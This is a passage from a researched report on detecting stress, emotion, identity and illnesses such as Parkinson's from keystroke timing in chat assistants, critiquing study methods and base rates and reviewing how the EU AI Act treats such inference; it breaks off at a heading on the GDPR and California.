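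Some evidence suggests that people adjust what they write to a chatbot when they worry that it will be stored. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions about using ChatGPT for mental health, found users who feared that the company might keep everything they typed, some of whom changed their prompts to protect their privacy. These users were thinking of messages they would send, and the analysis can't show how common the behaviour is or how much people left out.

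In Sleeper and colleagues' diary study, about a third of the participants said that taking part had made them more aware of what they posted and what they held back, although none felt that it had changed their behaviour. They knew that researchers were collecting their unshared thoughts, but having to report each one may have been enough to make them more attentive.

To test whether people write drafts differently when they expect them to be read, researchers could tell one randomly chosen group of users that the assistant reads their drafts and another that it receives only what they send. They could then compare how much each group deletes, how often it pastes finished text, and which subjects it raises. To keep the promise to the second group, the software would have to count deletions on the user's device without transmitting any words, much as Das and Kramer's did. If the first group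 deleted less and pasted more, the drafts an assistant collected after announcing that it reads them would differ from the ones people write in private.

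## Detecting stress and emotion from typing rhythm

People who expect someone to read their drafts can choose their words more carefully, but they can't easily control the length of every key press, so their typing rhythm might reveal a feeling that their words don't. Researchers have looked for stress, anger, sadness and calm in key timings, with scores ranging from chance level to 94%. Much of that range comes from how each study defined the feeling and whose typing it tested.

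### From arousal to the keys

Psychologists often describe feelings on two scales. Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy to agitated, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Stress usually combines high arousal with low valence.

Arousal could affect typing through the muscles and attention. Tense muscles make fine finger movements harder to control, which could change how long a typist holds each key and how often they hit the wrong one. Worry takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, leaving less for planning the next words and noticing mistakes.

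Stress does not necessarily make a person type faster or slower. In 1997, Van Gemmert and Van Galen proposed that stress adds random variation, or "neuromotor noise", to the signals that drive the muscles. If this makes a typist less accurate, they can slow down, which lengthens the intervals between keystrokes, or keep up the pace and make more errors, which leads to more deletions.

The kind of stress also matters. Time pressure speeds people up and hard problems slow them down, but people might say they feel stressed in either case. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026) had 29 people answer 48 multiple-choice questions on a web page. They recorded the mouse, eyes, heart and skin, but not the keyboard. Without a countdown, people took an average of 17.1 seconds to answer hard questions and 13.5 seconds to answer easy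 ones. A 15-second countdown shortened the average for hard questions to 12.0 seconds.

Studies also conflict on how negative emotions affect typing speed. *Keystroke Dynamics Patterns While Writing Positive and Negative Opinions* (Kołakowska and Landowska, 2021) cites one study in which people typed more slowly during negative emotions and another that linked confusion and frustration to fast, careless typing.

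In *The Effect of Socially Evaluated Multitasking Stress on Typing Rhythms*, Wetherell, Lau and Maxion (2023) looked for a change that all stressed typists share. They had 116 people type a six-word phrase 80 times, juggle several tasks for 15 minutes under critical evaluation, and type the phrase another 80 times. Heart measurements and mood ratings confirmed that the tasks were stressful. Programs could recognize each person's stressed typing, but the features that worked differed from person to person, and the researchers found no universal marker.

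Everyone typed the calm phrases first, so practice or tired fingers could also explain some of the difference. The programs had about 2,400 characters of the same repeated phrase from each person before the stressful tasks and as many afterwards. Even if stress explains the whole difference, a chat assistant would need a similarly long sample of each user's typing, with some of it labelled as stressed.

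Stress may affect the muscles in ways that a keystroke log doesn't record. Exposito, Hernandez and Picard (2018), in *Affective Keys*, asked 11 people to write on a smartphone about a recent stressful experience and a relaxing one. Typing pressure rose along with self-reported stress. Ordinary keyboards don't report pressure, so a chat box on a computer gets only the timing.

### Laboratory tests

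In an early experiment, Vizer, Zhou and Sears (2009) had 24 people write made-up emails in a neutral condition, under cognitive stress and under physical stress. Their program distinguished cognitive stress from the neutral condition with 75% accuracy and physical stress with 62.5%. The sample was so small that each person accounts for about 4 percentage points. The program also used linguistic features, such as the number of different words, so these scores don't measure typing rhythm alone.

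Lee and colleagues (2015) played an emotional sound to 41 people, who then typed the same nine digits. Arousal affected how long they held each key and the gaps between keys, but valence did not affect any typing measure. If that holds generally, timing might show that a user is agitated without showing whether they are anxious or delighted.

Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) studied 12 people outside the laboratory. The participants used a computer as usual, rated their emotions from time to time, and retyped fixed texts. According to Kołakowska and Landowska, the programs recognized six states, including nervousness, sadness and tiredness, with accuracies between 77.4% and 87.8%. These were the best results among the 15 emotions studied, so they are partly luck. *Stress detection in computer users from keyboard and mouse dynamics* (Pepa, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2021) lists the same study's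 accuracy as below 75%, perhaps because it compares stress detectors rather than the best-recognized emotions.

*Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?* describes two experiments in which participants typed short, password-like strings, so the stress-detection program couldn't use their choice of words. In the laboratory, researchers told 53 people that they were taking a monitored performance test, then gave them hard sums with a seven-second limit, a ticking sound and a failure noise. The same people also did easy sums described as an exercise. Online, 924 people counted shapes, either as an "intelligence test" or as an easier exercise.

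Participants reported more stress in the harder conditions, but the researchers found few changes in typing across the 11 features they tested, after correcting for the number of tests. In the laboratory, only the average latency between keys differed, at 589 milliseconds under high stress and 570 under low stress. Online, only the variability of dwell times changed differently in the two groups. No program identified the condition better than chance, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's usual typing. They also noted that Vizer and colleagues had collected standardized texts but published results only for the free writing, which could mean that other null results remain unpublished.

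These experiments could have missed a small effect. Each laboratory participant typed only 42 digits per condition, using one hand because the other had electrodes attached. Wetherell and colleagues had far more typing from each person and trained a separate program for each. Their results are compatible with the laboratory results if stress changes typing slightly and differently from person to person.

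Kołakowska and Landowska asked students to write about their best and worst teachers and courses, and analyzed 196 opinions from 49 of them. Twelve of 51 typing features appeared to differ between positive and negative opinions, but only the share of key presses that were spaces remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That share depends largely on word length, so the finished text would contain much of the same information.

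Their best program classified 123 of the 196 opinions correctly (63%) after subtracting each student's average typing, and 56% without that adjustment. When the researchers also tried to predict the students' ratings of their own mood, their best F1 score was 0.76, for pleasure. The program was right 76% of the time, but always answering "high pleasure" would have been right 86% of the time.

### Why one study reached 94%

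Maalej, Kallel and Sanchez Medina (2022), in *Investigating Keystroke Dynamics and their Relevance for Real-time Emotion Recognition*, built a dataset called EmoSurv. Visitors to a website typed fixed and free texts before and after watching film clips chosen to make them angry, sad, calm or happy. The researchers kept data from 88 of 124 participants and trained programs to choose among these emotions and a neutral state.

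| Version of the data | Best accuracy, fixed text | Best accuracy, free text |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, after cleaning | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Rescaled for each person and task | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Rescaled, then resampled | 93.9% | 90.2% |

Maalej and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Each row described a key press and its timing relative to the next two keys. They split the rows without describing any step that kept one person's rows together. The fixed-text data had 17,338 rows, or about 200 per person, so a random split would put almost everyone in both the training and the test data. Neighbouring rows also shared some key presses.

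Rescaling the timings probably introduced another problem. For each task, the researchers subtracted the mean of a person's timings and divided by the standard deviation. They defined a task as a paragraph typed in one emotional state, so the rescaling relied on timings already grouped by the emotion they were trying to detect.

For example, suppose someone's dwell times average 100 milliseconds in the calm paragraph, with a standard deviation of 30, and 105 in the angry one, with a standard deviation of 28. A 90-millisecond press has a standardized value of −0.333 in the calm paragraph and −0.536 in the angry one. Because the software recorded whole milliseconds, only certain standardized values could occur in each paragraph. A program trained on other rows from the same paragraph could identify the paragraph from those values without learning anything about calm or anger. This may explain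 much of the jump from 34% to 76%.

Resampling made the test easier still. The researchers drew rows at random with replacement, so a row could appear several times, and they did this before splitting the data. If the new set was as large as the old one, the chance that a test row had an exact copy in the training data was:

- 1 − e^(−0.9) = 59%

A program that got all the copied rows right and 75% of the others would score about 90%, so copying alone could account for most of the final rise in accuracy. The original accuracy of 37.6% is a better guide to how much emotion the timings revealed. Its kappa of 0.136 implies a chance level of about 28%. Even this result came from testing the program on people it had already seen.

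### Typing at home and at work

Pepa and colleagues had 62 volunteers complete eight tasks on their own computers, mostly while working remotely during the pandemic, and rate their stress from 1 to 10 after each task. The researchers grouped the ratings into low, medium and high. Their keyboard detector was 76% accurate on 90-second stretches of typing from people whose data had not been used to train it.

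It is hard to say how much better that is than always answering "medium". The researchers extracted 429 stretches of typing, and 222 of them (52%) were labeled medium. But their published table of errors covers only 76 stretches, 54 of them medium, so that answer would score 71% on the table. The detector found seven of the table's 15 high-stress stretches.

Only two of the tasks involved typing. In the easy one, people copied a text at their own speed, and in the hard one they typed fast dictation that they couldn't pause. A detector could therefore appear to recognize stress when it had only learned the rhythm of dictation. Pepa and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of the task from the effects of stress is still an open problem.

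Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, in *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* (2023), had 90 people do realistic office work in a laboratory at ETH Zurich. According to IFLScience, half worked undisturbed, while the others received repeated chat messages and were asked to take part in a job interview. The best program using both mouse and keyboard data had an average F1 score of 0.625 for three levels of self-reported stress. It did better than heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which researchers often use to measure stress.

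The same group then tried the method in real offices. In *One does not fit all*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025) collected mouse, keyboard and heart data, along with stress ratings, from 36 employees over eight weeks. They measured performance with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the program ranks all moments by stress in the same order as the employee, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

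| Program | Spearman's correlation | Approximate chance of ranking two moments correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other employees | 0.078 | 53% |
| Trained on the same employee, mouse and keyboard only | 0.188 | 56% |
| Best combination of program and data, same employee | 0.296 | 60% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores and ratings follow bell curves. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The third row may also be too optimistic, since the best score among several programs is partly due to luck.

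Training on each employee's own data improved the results, as personal training did in Park and colleagues' study of expertise, but the improvement was small, even with weeks of labelled data. The researchers described stress detection from field data as still challenging.

Long-term recordings of a few people are no more encouraging. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (2021), from Alan Smeaton's team at Dublin City University, compared the typing of only two people with their heart rate variability and found little correlation, although a Research Features article on the team's work describes the link between key timing and stress as "established". *Keystroke Dynamics as Part of Lifelogging* (2020) recorded four people for over six months and found no correlation between typing speed and the previous night's sleep score. The researchers suspected that a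 single nightly score was too crude to measure fatigue, which changes through the day.

### What counts as stressed

These studies don't all try to detect the same thing. Their labels fall into three groups.

| Label | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Induced condition | What the researcher did to the person | The person may stay calm, or the task may change typing directly |
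| Self-report | What the person noticed and was willing to say | People may misjudge or hide a feeling, or use the scale differently |
| Physiological reading | Activity in the body | Exercise, caffeine and excitement can also affect it |

The condition an experiment assigns people to can be a poor guide to how they feel. In the online experiment with 924 people, stress ratings in the two groups differed by at most 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves, even a program that knew each person's rating could identify the right group only about 54% of the time. The failure to identify the group from typing is therefore only weak evidence about whether typing reveals felt stress. The researchers also tried to predict ratings of arousal and valence directly, which is a more informative test, and that failed too.

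Kołakowska and Landowska's students wrote negative opinions without necessarily feeling bad. They rated their pleasure on a nine-point scale where 1 was the most pleasant, and the average was 4.14 after negative opinions and 3.24 after positive ones, both on the pleasant side of the midpoint. A program trained to recognize negative opinions would mostly learn from people in a fairly good mood. The researchers warn that neither the assigned task nor the self-report necessarily reflects the true emotional state.

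Maalej and colleagues avoided self-reports because people might misreport their feelings, and instead labeled each person's emotion by the clip they had watched. They checked that people had paid attention, but not what they felt. The clip meant to cause anger showed a drunk man attacking his wife, which could just as easily make a viewer afraid, disgusted or sad.

Liu and colleagues labeled the same answers in two ways, by whether the question had a countdown and by whether people reported feeling stressed. The countdown made people blink less and rest the mouse less often. People who reported stress didn't show this pattern, but their pupils were wider and they changed the direction of the mouse more often. Both the countdown and self-reported stress were associated with higher skin conductance, a measure of sweating. People sometimes reported high stress on easy questions with a countdown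 and low stress on hard questions without one.

Liu and colleagues' best program predicted self-reports with 52% accuracy and assigned conditions with 45%, with four categories in each case. The same type of program scored 46% and 35% on people who weren't in its training data. They interpret the difference as evidence that subjective experience matters. But the conditions were equally common by design and the self-reports were not, so part of the difference may come from predicting the more common answers. Macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.35 for both kinds of label in the first test.

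The choice of label also affects the claim that typing is a better sign of stress than the heart. In the office experiment at ETH Zurich, programs predicted people's ratings of their own stress better from mouse and keyboard data than from heart rate variability. That doesn't show that mouse and keyboard data are better for detecting the body's stress response. Someone could have a strong physical response but rate their stress as low, and a prediction of high stress from their heart data would then count as an error.

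### How many alarms would be correct

Laboratory studies often have equal numbers of stressed and unstressed samples, but most users of a chat assistant are probably not stressed at any given moment. The share of a detector's alarms that would be correct depends on the base rate of stress among users, the detector's sensitivity (also called recall), and its specificity, which is the share of unstressed people it correctly classifies as unstressed.

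With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c:

- precision = s·b ÷ [s·b + (1 − c)·(1 − b)]

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 75% each, and 10,000 people use the assistant.

| Base rate | Stressed users | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 1,875 | 1,875 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 750 | 2,250 | 25% |
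| 1% | 100 | 75 | 2,475 | 3% |

If 10% of users were stressed, three out of four alarms would be false. A program that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate, compared with 75% for the detector, but it would miss everyone who was stressed. For half the alarms to be correct, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be 90%, or 99% if only 1% of users were stressed.

The base rate of stress depends on how stress is defined. According to *Lessons From 3 Longitudinal Sensor-Based Human Behavior Assessment Field Studies*, a quarter of employees in the European Union have experienced frequent or constant stress at work. That doesn't mean a quarter are stressed when they type a particular message. The base rate would be much lower for severe distress than for mild pressure.

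The assumed 75% is also optimistic compared with the field results. A detector with the assumed sensitivity and specificity would rank a stressed moment above a calm one at least 75% of the time, but in real offices even the best personalized programs ranked two moments correctly only about 60% of the time.

### Why repeated readings may not help

An operator could wait for several alarms before concluding that a user was stressed. This would work well if the detector's errors were independent. Each alarm would then triple the odds that the user was stressed, because a stressed user is three times as likely as an unstressed one to set off the detector (75% against 25%).

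But many errors would probably repeat, because a person with an injured hand, an unfamiliar keyboard or a second language may type unusually in every message. Yang and Qin (2025), in *Identify user features impacting keystroke, mouse and touchscreen dynamics*, surveyed 107 people about what affects their typing and identified language proficiency, typing skill, hand use and task urgency as important, along with emotion. Most of these factors don't change from one message to the next.

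Suppose the detector always repeats its first verdict for half the users, and its errors are independent for the other half. The probability of n alarms in a row is then:

- stressed user: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75ⁿ
- user who isn't stressed: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25ⁿ

With a base rate of 10%, the share of flagged users who are really stressed would be:

| Alarms in a row | All errors independent | Verdict repeats for half the users |
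|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% |
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 5 | 96% | 30% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 26% |

If the detector never changes its answer for half the users, ten alarms in a row are hardly more informative than one, because most people with such a long run belong to that half. If the errors were independent, ten alarms would be almost conclusive. This calculation assumes that the user's state stays the same. If stress comes and goes, alarms from different days don't concern the same episode.

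Comparing each person's typing with their own usual rhythm would remove some of the repeated errors. But if the assistant learned that rhythm during a difficult month, the detector might treat stressed typing as normal and raise an alarm when the person relaxed.

### Typing compared with asking, reading and context

When a study uses self-reports as labels, a typing-based detector can't outperform them, because its score measures how closely it reproduces each person's answer. Typing could still be useful where asking is impractical or people won't answer honestly. But a study that relies on honest ratings can't show how well its detector works on people who lie about their feelings.

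The evidence that typing rhythm reveals emotion better than the text does is also weak. Kołakowska and Landowska's program used typing rhythm to identify positive and negative opinions with 63% accuracy. But someone reading a student's opinion of the worst teacher they had ever had would rarely need the timings to tell that it was negative. The researchers left a test of the texts themselves to future work.

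Combining typing data with the text itself may help. Kołakowska and Landowska cite a system that warned social network users about negative or stressed messages as they wrote them, and it worked better when it combined typing data with sentiment analysis of the text. In Yoshida and colleagues' study of stuck writers, adding behavioural data also improved a language model's predictions from text. Neither result shows that key timing alone would add much to what a modern language model could infer from a chat message.

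Context could explain many of the typing changes that might suggest stress. Someone filling in a form five minutes before a deadline is probably under pressure, and an assistant that knows about the deadline may learn little from faster typing. If it doesn't know, it can't tell whether the user is typing faster because of stress, because the subject is familiar, or because they are copying from a document. The law may also ban employers from some kinds of emotion inference at work, however accurate the detector is.

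Researchers could measure how much key timings help detect stress by training separate programs on context, text and timings, then one on context and text together and one on all three. They would need to test the programs on people whose data wasn't used in training, with stress about as common as it is in everyday use, and compare the results with answers to a plain question such as "Are you under pressure right now?" If the program trained on all three did no better than the one trained on context and text, there would be little reason to collect the timings.

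## Identity, health and the legal status of typing data

Training a stress detector on a person's own typing improves it only a little, but a few sentences can be enough to identify who is typing. Some illnesses also change how a person types over months or years. European and Californian laws regulate the use of typing data to identify people and to infer illness, but they define biometric data differently.

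### How software recognizes a typist

Shadman and colleagues describe a basic procedure in which a system stores a template of how a person types during an enrolment period, then compares new typing with the template to produce a matching score. Recent systems use a neural network to turn each stretch of typing into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that works like coordinates. The network learns to place samples from one person close together and samples from different people far apart.

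Acien, Morales and colleagues (2022) built one such network, described in *TypeNet*. It works on 50 keystrokes at a time:

1. For each keystroke, the software records which key it was, the dwell time, and three intervals to the next key: press to press, release to press, and release to release. Fifty keystrokes therefore produce 250 numbers.
2. The network reads the keystrokes in order and produces a vector of 128 numbers.
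3. The software measures the distance from this vector to each vector stored for the person, usually five, and averages the distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the system accepts the typist.

For a new vector x and stored vectors s(1) to s(5):

- distance: d(x, s) = √[(x₁ − s₁)² + … + (x₁₂₈ − s₁₂₈)²]
- score: [d(x, s(1)) + … + d(x, s(5))] ÷ 5

The researchers trained the network on three samples at a time, two from one person (a and p) and one from someone else (n). The training penalty was max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + m), where d is the distance between two samples' vectors and m is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only when the squared distance between the same person's samples is smaller than the squared distance between different people's samples by at least m. After training on 68,000 people, the network could produce vectors for people who were not in the training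 data, so an operator could enrol a new user without retraining it.

The question about tiredness took 64 key presses, more than a TypeNet sample contains. Six messages of that length would give a chat assistant five samples to store and one to compare with them.

### Error rates

TypeNet's equal error rate was 2.2% on desktop keyboards and 9.2% on touchscreens. The error rose only moderately when the researchers enlarged the test to 100,000 people. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) describes a later network that had the lowest error rates in a public competition for keystroke verification. It also used five stored samples of about 50 characters each.

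| Keyboard | People tested | Equal error rate, separate threshold for each person | Equal error rate, one threshold for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 15,000 | 0.77% | 3.25% |
| Mobile | 5,000 | 1.03% | 3.61% |

The last column is the better guide to ordinary use, because finding the best threshold for one person requires knowing which test samples are genuine, and an operator doesn't know that in advance. A service that accepts fewer impostors also rejects more genuine users. Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), who ran the competition, reported in *KVC-onGoing* that the best system rejected 12% of genuine samples on desktop keyboards and 17% on phones when it accepted 1% of impostors.

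These results are for verification, in which the system checks one claimed identity. *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems* distinguishes this from identification, in which the system searches a whole database for the typist. Identification is much harder when the database is large. If a company had templates for 100,000 people and a 3.25% error rate, an anonymous sample would match about 3,250 wrong people and usually the right one too. The operator could rank the matches or narrow them by location, but typing alone would often leave many candidates. If four people in a household shared an account, the chance that any of the other three also matched would be only about 9%.

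Software has worked well at identifying people in small groups by their typing. Shadman and colleagues describe an experiment by Mondal and Bours with 64 students who each typed at least 500 keystrokes in each of three online exams. Software trained on part of the first exam identified the typist with up to 89.7% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

Recognizing people by their typing is probably harder in a chat box than the largest tests suggest. TypeNet and Type2Branch both used data from an online typing test at Aalto University, in which volunteers memorized English sentences and typed them as accurately as they could. Each person's samples came from similar conditions, often on one device within minutes, so the network may have relied partly on differences between keyboards or sessions. People also pause and revise more when composing a question than when reproducing a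 sentence.

Typing habits change over time too. Subash and colleagues reviewed 81 articles and concluded that current systems can't adapt to these changes and so reject genuine users more often. The datasets that could test this are much smaller than Aalto's. One study followed 148 people over 28 days and had some of them switch keyboards, and another recorded 103 people's everyday typing over two and a half years.

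### Why habits are easier to detect than moods

A person's average dwell time in a message combines a lasting habit, any effect of their current mood, and random variation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that habits differ between people with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, stress adds 3 milliseconds, and random variation between messages has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Identifying a person then differs from detecting stress because differences in habit are typically larger than the random variation, while the effect of stress is smaller.

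Software can recognize someone by averaging their typing times over many messages. Averaging ten messages reduces the random variation from 10 milliseconds to about 3 (10 ÷ √10), while the typing habits of two people picked at random differ by about 17 milliseconds on average. Combining many keys and intervals separates people more clearly.

To detect stress in one message, software has to find a 3-millisecond change within 10 milliseconds of random variation. Even if it knew the person's usual timing, and people were stressed half the time, the best possible cutoff would be right 56% of the time. If it didn't know the usual timing, accuracy would fall to 53%. Averaging ten messages helps only if the stress lasts through all of them.

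Identity labels are also better than stress labels. An account name is usually a reliable record of who typed a message, and collecting it doesn't interrupt the user.

### Parkinson's disease

A chronic illness lasts long enough for software to average weeks of typing data. Parkinson's disease damages the brain's control of movement, making movements slower and less regular. This can affect how evenly a person presses and releases keys, even when their typing is otherwise normal.

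Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2016), in *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease*, tested 42 people in the early stages of the disease and 43 people without it. Their program used only dwell times, which don't reveal what someone wrote, and converted patterns in their sequence into a score for motor symptoms. The score distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for alternately tapping two keys and 0.61 for tapping a single key.

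*Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson's Disease via Natural Typing Interaction With Keyboards* (Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on people's ordinary typing at home. The AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.83 in the clinic, and the program correctly identified 73% of people with Parkinson's and 69% of those without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers* (Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues, 2022) combined results from many studies and found an average sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 83% for Parkinson's disease, but the results varied widely between studies.

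These studies show a substantial difference between groups. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 means the two groups' averages are about 1.2 standard deviations apart. A cutoff halfway between them would still misclassify 27% of each group.

Diagnosis of one person also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. About half of the participants in the 2016 study had Parkinson's disease, compared with roughly 1% of people over 60. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 people.

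| Share who have the disease | Alarms that are correct, using the 2022 average | Alarms that are correct, using the 2018 home results |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced study | 83% | 70% |
| 20%, as might happen in a specialist clinic | 56% | 37% |
| 1%, as among people over 60 | 5% | 2% |

An assistant that warned every older user with unusual dwell times would therefore alarm roughly 20 healthy people for each person it warned correctly, even at the better of the two published levels. Arthritis, an injured hand or a stiff keyboard might also cause unusual dwell times, and the controls in a small study may include few people with those problems. A doctor could still use the score to track whether the movements of someone already diagnosed are changing.

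### Depression and bipolar disorder

BiAffect is a research app that replaces the iPhone's keyboard and records typing behaviour but not the words. *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata* (Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues, 2018) compared typing data from nine people with bipolar disorder, a condition that involves episodes of depression and mania, to clinical ratings of each person's symptoms. The typing data included intervals between keys, use of autocorrect and movement of the phone.

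The study's statistical models accounted for 63% of the variation in depression ratings and 34% of the variation in mania ratings. Those figures include stable differences between the nine people as well as changes in each person's mood. If one participant was usually more depressed than the others, the model could account for that without detecting when they got worse. The result justified a larger study but doesn't show how well the app would work for someone new.

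*Effects of mood and aging on keystroke dynamics metadata and their diurnal patterns* (Vesel, Rashidisabet and colleagues, 2020) draws on more than 14 million key presses from 250 users, 147 of whom had completed at least one depression questionnaire. Users with more severe depression typed at a more variable speed, made more errors and had shorter typing sessions.

The associations were statistically significant, but with 86,541 typing sessions, even a small average difference can be significant. The researchers did not test whether software could pick out which users were depressed. They also found that older people typed more slowly and variably, and that typing was fastest and steadiest around midday, so someone's uneven typing at 11 p.m. could reflect depression, age or the hour. The link with mood remained after the researchers adjusted for age and time across the whole sample, but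 this adjustment doesn't show which cause applies to one person.

### Typing style and typed words under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a system that infers emotions from the way someone types therefore uses biometric data, but one that infers them from written text doesn't. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) keep this distinction and group stylometry, the measurement of writing style, with text.

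The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply when an assistant uses dwell times to infer that a user is angry, but not when it infers this from the user writing "this is useless". Whether the rules apply depends on the data the system uses, not on how private or accurate the conclusion is. This can produce odd results, since a user's words often indicate their mood more clearly than their typing rhythm does.

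Unsent drafts appear to count as text, because their words are the same kind of data as those in a sent message. Neither set of guidelines discusses drafts, pauses or deletions separately. If an operator summarized the pauses in a sentence and put it in the model's input, as Park and colleagues did with timings, the summary probably wouldn't count as ordinary text for legal purposes, because the numbers would still come from measuring how the person typed.

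### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to organizations that use them. In its guidelines, the European Commission justifies the ban by the unequal power between employers and workers and between schools and students, and by concerns stated in the Act about the scientific basis of emotion recognition.

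Under the guidelines, the medical exception covers therapeutic uses of approved medical devices but not general stress monitoring. Systems that detect burnout or depression among employees remain banned, so an employer could not install software like BiAffect to find depressed staff, even to help them. The guidelines also bar employers from using digital assistants to measure workers' anxiety or boredom. There is an exception where stress or lost concentration creates a specific danger, such as when someone is operating dangerous machinery, but the employer may not then use the data to judge the worker's performance.

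The EU AI Act's definition of emotion excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the Act doesn't specify whether stress is an emotion or a physical state, but infers from how the guidelines treat stress monitoring that the Commission regards it as an emotion. A company might try to avoid the ban by calling its detector a fatigue monitor, but that would be hard to defend if the program had learned from people's stress ratings.

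In education, the guidelines allow a language-learning app to infer emotions if people use it on their own, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. A boredom detector like Bixler and D'Mello's would be banned in a university course. A program that predicts only whether a student will solve an exercise, like Kofune and colleagues', doesn't infer an emotion and seems to fall outside this ban, although other rules may apply.

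The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes it as unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function. Inferring emotions would be a secondary function for chat assistants, whose main job is to answer questions. The guidelines suggest that the ban covers such systems. In one of their examples, a university may use eye tracking during online exams to detect unauthorized material, but the system falls under the ban if the university also uses it to detect anxiety.

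### Whether the ban covers intentions

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but the article containing the ban mentions only emotions. Lawyers disagree about whether an employer may, for instance, use typing rhythm to predict that someone intends to resign.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025) concludes that the ban covers intentions. The law firm relies on paragraph 245 of the guidelines, which extends the ban to systems "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions". The next paragraphs call for a broad interpretation of both terms. Wolters Kluwer's article supports this reading because guessing a worker's plans can cause the same harm as guessing their feelings.

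The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the ban covers intentions, because neither the ban nor the recital explaining it mentions them and the guidelines never define the word. The emotions the guidelines list, such as anger and shame, are reactions, while an intention concerns something a person may do later. One of their examples, a student who is "furious and about to become violent", combines the two, and the guidelines don't explain whether predicting violence would be enough by itself for the ban to apply.

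Freshfields reads the guidelines more accurately, because paragraph 245 addresses the point directly. The argument from the Act's wording is still strong, since lawmakers wrote "emotions or intentions" in one article and only "emotions" in another. The guidelines can't settle the question because, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), they are non-binding and authoritative interpretation is reserved for the EU's Court of Justice. The Dutch data protection authority includes intentions, so a company operating in the Netherlands would take a considerable risk by relying on the narrower reading.

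### Rules outside work and education

Elsewhere, the Act permits systems that infer emotion from biometric data but classes them as high-risk and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices mention online marketing that uses customers' keystrokes to infer emotions and choose advertisements. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover this, but the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation might.

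The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems by 16 months.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition, Article 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |

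Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires an organization that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, except in certain uses that the law permits for detecting crime. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives older systems more time to comply with Article 50's rule on marking AI-generated content, but it doesn't delay the duty to inform. An organization whose consumer assistant inferred frustration from typing rhythm would therefore already have to tell users, although the high-risk requirements don't yet apply.

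A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 will be exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly after that date or a public authority uses it. A company with a typing-based emotion detector therefore has a reason to release it before then. But assistants change often, and a significant change to the detector's design could end the exemption.

Some systems on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the requirements because they perform only minor tasks. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The European Commission's draft guidelines define profiling as automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or behaviour. A detector that labels an identified user as stressed would almost certainly meet that definition.

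The Act also treats remote biometric identification as high-risk. This category covers systems that compare someone's biometric data with a database without their active involvement. Hogan Lovells reports that under the draft guidelines it would include using keystrokes to find out who typed a fraudulent message. A login check would fall outside the category because the user actively takes part by typing a phrase.

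Inferring illness may count as biometric categorization, which means assigning people to groups based on their biometric data. According to the Commission's examples, it isn't emotion recognition. The Act bans biometric categorization by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. Categorization by other sensitive characteristics, including health, is high-risk. A program that used dwell times to label users as likely to have Parkinson's disease would therefore probably fall outside the ban but have to meet the high-risk requirements.

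### Narrower definitions in the GDPR and California

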